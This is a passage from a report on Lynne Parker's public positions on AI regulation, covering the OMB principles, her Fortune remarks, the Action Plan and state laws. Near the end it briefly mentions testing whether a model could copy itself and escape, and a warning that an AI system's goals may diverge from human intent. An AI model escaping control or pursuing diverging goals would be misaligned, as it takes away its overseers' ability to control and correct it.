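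Under Parker's 2023 proposal, NIST would write the risk framework, and OMB and the council would help agencies apply it. The White House would not be in charge of technical findings. That division matters even more for a testing centre. If two agencies assess the same chatbot differently, a coordinator can usefully tell them to agree on a method. But a finding that a company's new model is dangerous is useful only if people believe that nobody with a stake in it could have changed it.

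## Her statements on regulation and trustworthy AI, 2020 to 2025

Parker's third position, on government rules for private companies, has shifted a good deal in emphasis. In 2020 she warned against blanket regulation, in 2021 she praised the European Union's draft AI law, and in 2025 she spoke of "American AI dominance". She was a White House official each time, under a different administration.

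### The OMB regulatory principles

The executive order that set up the American AI Initiative required OMB to advise agencies on regulating AI in the private sector. Parker and Michael Kratsios presented the draft guidance to reporters on 6 January 2020, and the White House released it the next day. According to Next TV's *CES 2020* (2020), Parker listed ten principles: public trust, public participation, scientific integrity, risk assessment, costs and benefits, flexibility, fairness, transparency, safety and security, and coordination between agencies.

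Parker said the White House's proposed principles for regulating AI were "intentionally high-level," according to Inquirer Technology's *White House proposes guidelines for regulating the use of AI*. "We purposely wanted to avoid top-down, one-size-fits-all, blanket regulations," she said.

The principles were instructions to agencies and placed no duties on companies. VentureBeat reported that an agency that wanted to regulate AI would have to show that its rule followed them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews important draft rules before agencies can issue them, would decide whether it did. The principles did not cover the government's own use of AI, such as facial recognition by the police. They also did not bind independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, although a White House official told Next TV that those agencies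 would probably follow them voluntarily.

Officials said they had kept the principles general so that rules for drones could differ from rules for medical devices. The Department of Transportation would write the drone rules and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the medical ones. A drone regulator needs to know what happens when the software fails over a crowded street, while a medical regulator needs to know how often a tool misses a disease. A single rule for both would either be too vague to help or require tests irrelevant to one of them.

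The January draft was Vought's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), a memorandum from Russell Vought, then acting director of OMB. Vought (2020) signed the final version, under the same title, on 17 November. He told agencies to work through several steps before regulating:

1. Identify the problem, and check whether existing rules or action by companies already deal with it.
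2. Consider alternatives to a new rule, such as official guidance, pilot programmes that exempt companies from some regulations, or voluntary industry standards.
3. Compare the AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace.
4. Estimate the costs and benefits of each option, in money where possible.
5. Match the strictness of any rule to the size of the risk.

The comparison in step 3 matters most in practice. Suppose radiologists miss ten of every 100 tumours and an AI tool misses eight. Under Vought's guidance, regulators should presumably permit the tool because it reduces an existing risk. A regulator who looked only at the eight missed tumours might ban it, which is the kind of "precautionary approach" he told agencies to avoid. But a tool that does better on average could still do worse for one group of patients, and agencies were asked to consider that separately under the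 fairness principle.

### The dispute over the principles

Abigail Slater, a lawyer then at the Fox Corporation, made the case for the draft in The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?* She called it a clear win for "permissionless innovation", meaning that companies can release products without a regulator's prior approval. She argued that American technology policy had worked that way for more than two decades and that light regulation would also help the country compete with China. She acknowledged that some people would lose their jobs to AI and that it raised privacy concerns, but thought the White House had given more weight to the economic and security benefits.

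Slater somewhat overstated the win. The principles left existing approval systems in place, including the FDA's for medical devices, and allowed stricter rules where risks were higher.

Martijn Rasser of the think tank CNAS objected that the principles were vague, telling *Wired* that "anything that an agency produces could be shut down." The Washington Times (2020) repeated his remark and presented Parker's "intentionally high-level" comment as the reply. Her comment explains why the White House did not dictate the contents of a drone rule, but it does not address Rasser's objection, because more general principles give OIRA more freedom to decide that a rule breaches them.

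Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* gives the most detailed criticism of the final version. It also praises the guidance for treating each sector separately, concentrating on higher risks and relying on technical standards, and finds the ten principles consistent with what leading experts on AI ethics recommend. But it objects that agencies had to work through the principles before they could regulate, which turned a list of good aims into a checklist that could delay or block new rules.

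Brookings also disputes Vought's statement that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues". It argues that many do, because AI can make discrimination systematic, extend corporate surveillance and leave people unable to understand or challenge a decision. Regulators already had work to do on hiring software, self-driving vehicles and the algorithms that allocate health care. OIRA's small staff might also lack the expertise to judge the rules agencies sent them.

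The criticism of the checklist is persuasive, because Vought asked agencies to justify regulating and to consider what would be lost by not using AI, but did not ask them to justify leaving a known harm unregulated. It is harder to tell how much this mattered, because Joe Biden took office two months after the final version came out, and two years later most agencies had still not published the plans OMB had requested.

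### The Fortune interview of November 2021

By November 2021 Parker was working for Biden. At the Fortune conference where she described her office's goals, an interviewer asked whether the United States should have a vision for AI regulation similar to the EU's data protection law. Reilly reported that Parker answered that "the right regulation can actually spur innovation". She said that people will not use a technology they distrust, and that regulation is one way to build trust. She added that "just a patchwork of regulatory approaches" does not help innovation, and that democracies needed to work on this together.

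She then called the EU AI Act "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider". Fortune went further than she did, with a headline that the US "should model Europe's approach to regulation". ASME repeated the stronger version the following week in an item on how the US could follow Europe.

Even so, Parker's suggestion that Americans learn from Europe was notable. Less than two years earlier, in January 2020, her office had urged Europe to avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models", and Kratsios had hoped that the EU would use the American principles as its framework.

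### When an AI system should explain itself

Parker told Fortune that for people to trust an AI system, its decisions must in some cases be explainable, because people need to know if it reached them through "crazy reasoning". She did not think this was necessary for every system. Doctors prescribe some drugs because they work, without fully understanding how, and she was willing to treat AI the same way where no one's life or civil rights were at risk.

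An opaque automated system can do far more harm when it affects people's rights than when it arranges a warehouse's shelves. Richard Eppink, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union, described an example from Idaho at the 2023 Senate hearing where Parker also testified, according to Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023). A flawed automated system had led the state's Medicaid programme to deny funds to people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. They could not challenge the decisions because the system was proprietary and they had no access to it.

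Her comparison with medicines supports more regulation than she asked for. Patients can trust a drug that nobody fully understands because its maker had to test it, and a regulator had to approve it, before it went on sale. If testing is to replace explanation in AI, someone has to make sure the testing happens. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, proposed FDA-style safety testing for AI at another Senate hearing on the same day in 2023, but Parker has not publicly called for that much regulation.

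She also told Fortune that developers often had to choose between a highly accurate system that they didn't fully understand and a more understandable one that performed worse. She hoped that research would end this trade-off, but as of late 2026 it has not. The most capable AI systems are huge neural networks, and even their developers understand only part of how they work. Chatbots readily explain their answers, but these explanations may not match how they produced the answers.

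### Her remarks between White House jobs

Parker discussed guardrails for AI with FedScoop in August 2022, the month she left the White House. From October 2022 onwards, she spoke in a personal capacity.

On 6 October 2022 she said that agencies with authority over particular uses of AI should consider "what kind of regulation is needed" in their own fields, MeriTalk reported. She reasoned that American regulation already "revolves around the agencies". This was the sector-by-sector approach she had presented in 2020, but she now put more weight on agencies taking action. The same month, she spoke with Kratsios at an event run by Scale AI, his employer at the time, and recommended basing policy for responsible AI on the level of risk, according to the company's *The Future of AI in America* (2022).

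In her May 2023 Senate testimony, Parker again linked risk to trust, quoting NIST's view that managing AI's risks makes systems more trustworthy and so helps to "cultivate public trust". Her proposals covered only the government's own AI, but she hoped that responsible use by agencies would inspire companies to do the same. This hope does not show what she thought the law should require of companies.

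### The Paris summit and the AI Action Plan

Parker had returned to government by the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, which included Parker and Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser at OSTP. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled plans for officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments to attend. Staff of the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, did not attend.

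Reuters reported the cancellations from unnamed sources, who attributed the decision to the administration as a whole. Nothing on the public record connects Parker to the decision. Her attendance shows that the White House wanted her there, but it is not evidence that she wanted the institute's staff left out.

Later that month OSTP asked the public for ideas on the AI Action Plan. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Parker called the plan "the first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance". The White House also promised in the announcement to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. The text, including her quotation, did not mention trust, which had been central to her argument in 2021.

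The administration published the plan in July, with three parts covering accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security, according to the government's web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Parker was at OSTP while officials were writing the plan, but it is not publicly known which parts, if any, were her work.

### Whether her view changed

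Parker probably did not change her mind about regulation between 2020 and 2025. In October 2022, between her White House jobs, she was still recommending risk-based rules written by the agencies that know each field. If her views did change, they must have changed twice, with her support for regulation growing by 2021 and weakening by 2025.

A better explanation for her changes of emphasis is that she was speaking for her employers. Under Trump she warned about overregulation, under Biden she talked about technologies that "affirm democracies", and when Trump returned she promised dominance. In the Fortune interview, she attributed the language about democracies to "this administration".

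That cannot be the whole explanation, because her main argument of 2021 was already in the guidance from Trump's first term. The January 2020 draft said that AI adoption would depend on public trust. By November, Vought had added that regulation that reduces accidents can increase trust and so help AI industries grow. Parker told Fortune much the same a year later, under Biden. It is not known whether she had suggested the addition, but she could say that regulation can help innovation without abandoning the 2020 guidance.

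The evidence therefore suggests that Parker's view stayed steady, though she expressed it differently for different presidents. Biefeldt (2024) wrote in *Lynne Parker plans to level up Tennessee's approach to artificial intelligence* that her goal of policies that keep AI safe, ethical and beneficial "has always been the same". But this was the reporter's summary and adds little to Parker's own words.

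Both in and out of office, she has recommended matching oversight to risk and has linked this to public trust. There is much less evidence that she wants one consistent set of national rules for companies. That evidence is mainly her remark about a patchwork, which she made in office. Leaving regulation to separate agencies also tends to produce some variation in the rules.

"Risk-based" can describe very different policies. The EU AI Act and the 2020 OMB principles both match oversight to risk. But the EU law requires companies to meet detailed requirements before they sell a high-risk system, while an agency following the OMB principles could decide that the same system needs no new rule. Parker has spoken well of both approaches and has not explained publicly how she would choose between them.

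### European and state AI laws in late 2026

Parker praised the EU AI Act in 2021, when it was still a draft. That draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so her remark cannot count as approval of the whole law, which passed in 2024. The law bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and credit. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until December 2027.

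In the United States, the main dispute is whether the federal government should override state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, four months after Parker left, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, since a president cannot repeal a state law by himself.

The states have continued to regulate AI regardless. California's law on advanced AI has been in force since January 2026, and New York has opened registration for developers under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Federal officials have meanwhile relied on voluntary measures, including a framework for evaluating new models that the administration completed in August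 2026, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

Vought had already addressed the subject of this dispute in the 2020 guidance, writing that agencies could sometimes use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" but should consider holding back where a uniform national standard was not essential. On the January 2020 press call, an official whom VentureBeat did not name criticised local bans on facial recognition as overregulation.

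Parker does not appear to have said whether the federal government should override state laws. Her comment about a patchwork is weak evidence that she thinks it should, because she was answering a question about European regulation and went on to discuss cooperation between countries, without mentioning state laws.

### The risks she has named

Most of the dangers Parker has described in public come from people misusing AI or using it carelessly. In 2021 she told Fortune that authoritarian countries, including China, were using AI to repress people and suppress opinions. Her proposed response included privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers learn from data without exposing the people it describes. For example, hospitals in several democracies could train a shared model without handing over patients' records. She thought this could also offset the advantage China gets from its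 enormous stores of data.

When asked about criminals and others using machine learning in cyberattacks, Parker agreed that it was a challenge but said that many technologies have both good and bad uses. She recommended proper rules and governance. In her 2023 testimony, she focused on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

Parker discussed possible dangers of AI in a public lecture to about 125 people in Oak Ridge while she was running the AI Tennessee Initiative. A summary from the organiser, Friends of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists questions about malicious uses of AI, whether countries will have "AI armies", and how to avoid a "dystopian future". The organisers did not film the lecture, so her answers are not on record.

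A web search found no statement by Parker on existential risk, superintelligence or loss of control. The closest material is in the OMB guidance, which she presented but did not sign. In the January 2020 draft, Vought excluded "strong" or "general" AI, including systems that could improve their own abilities to human level or beyond, because he considered it "more theoretical". The final version dropped that explicit exclusion but still focused on narrow AI. In an appendix, Vought warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent".

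Parker's silence does not show that she dismisses these risks. On the day of her 2023 testimony, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a different Senate panel that developers should test whether a model could copy itself and escape, but her hearing was about the government's use of AI, so she had little reason to raise the subject there. She could have discussed it elsewhere during her more than two years outside government, but she seems to have focused mostly on education, research and the work of federal agencies.
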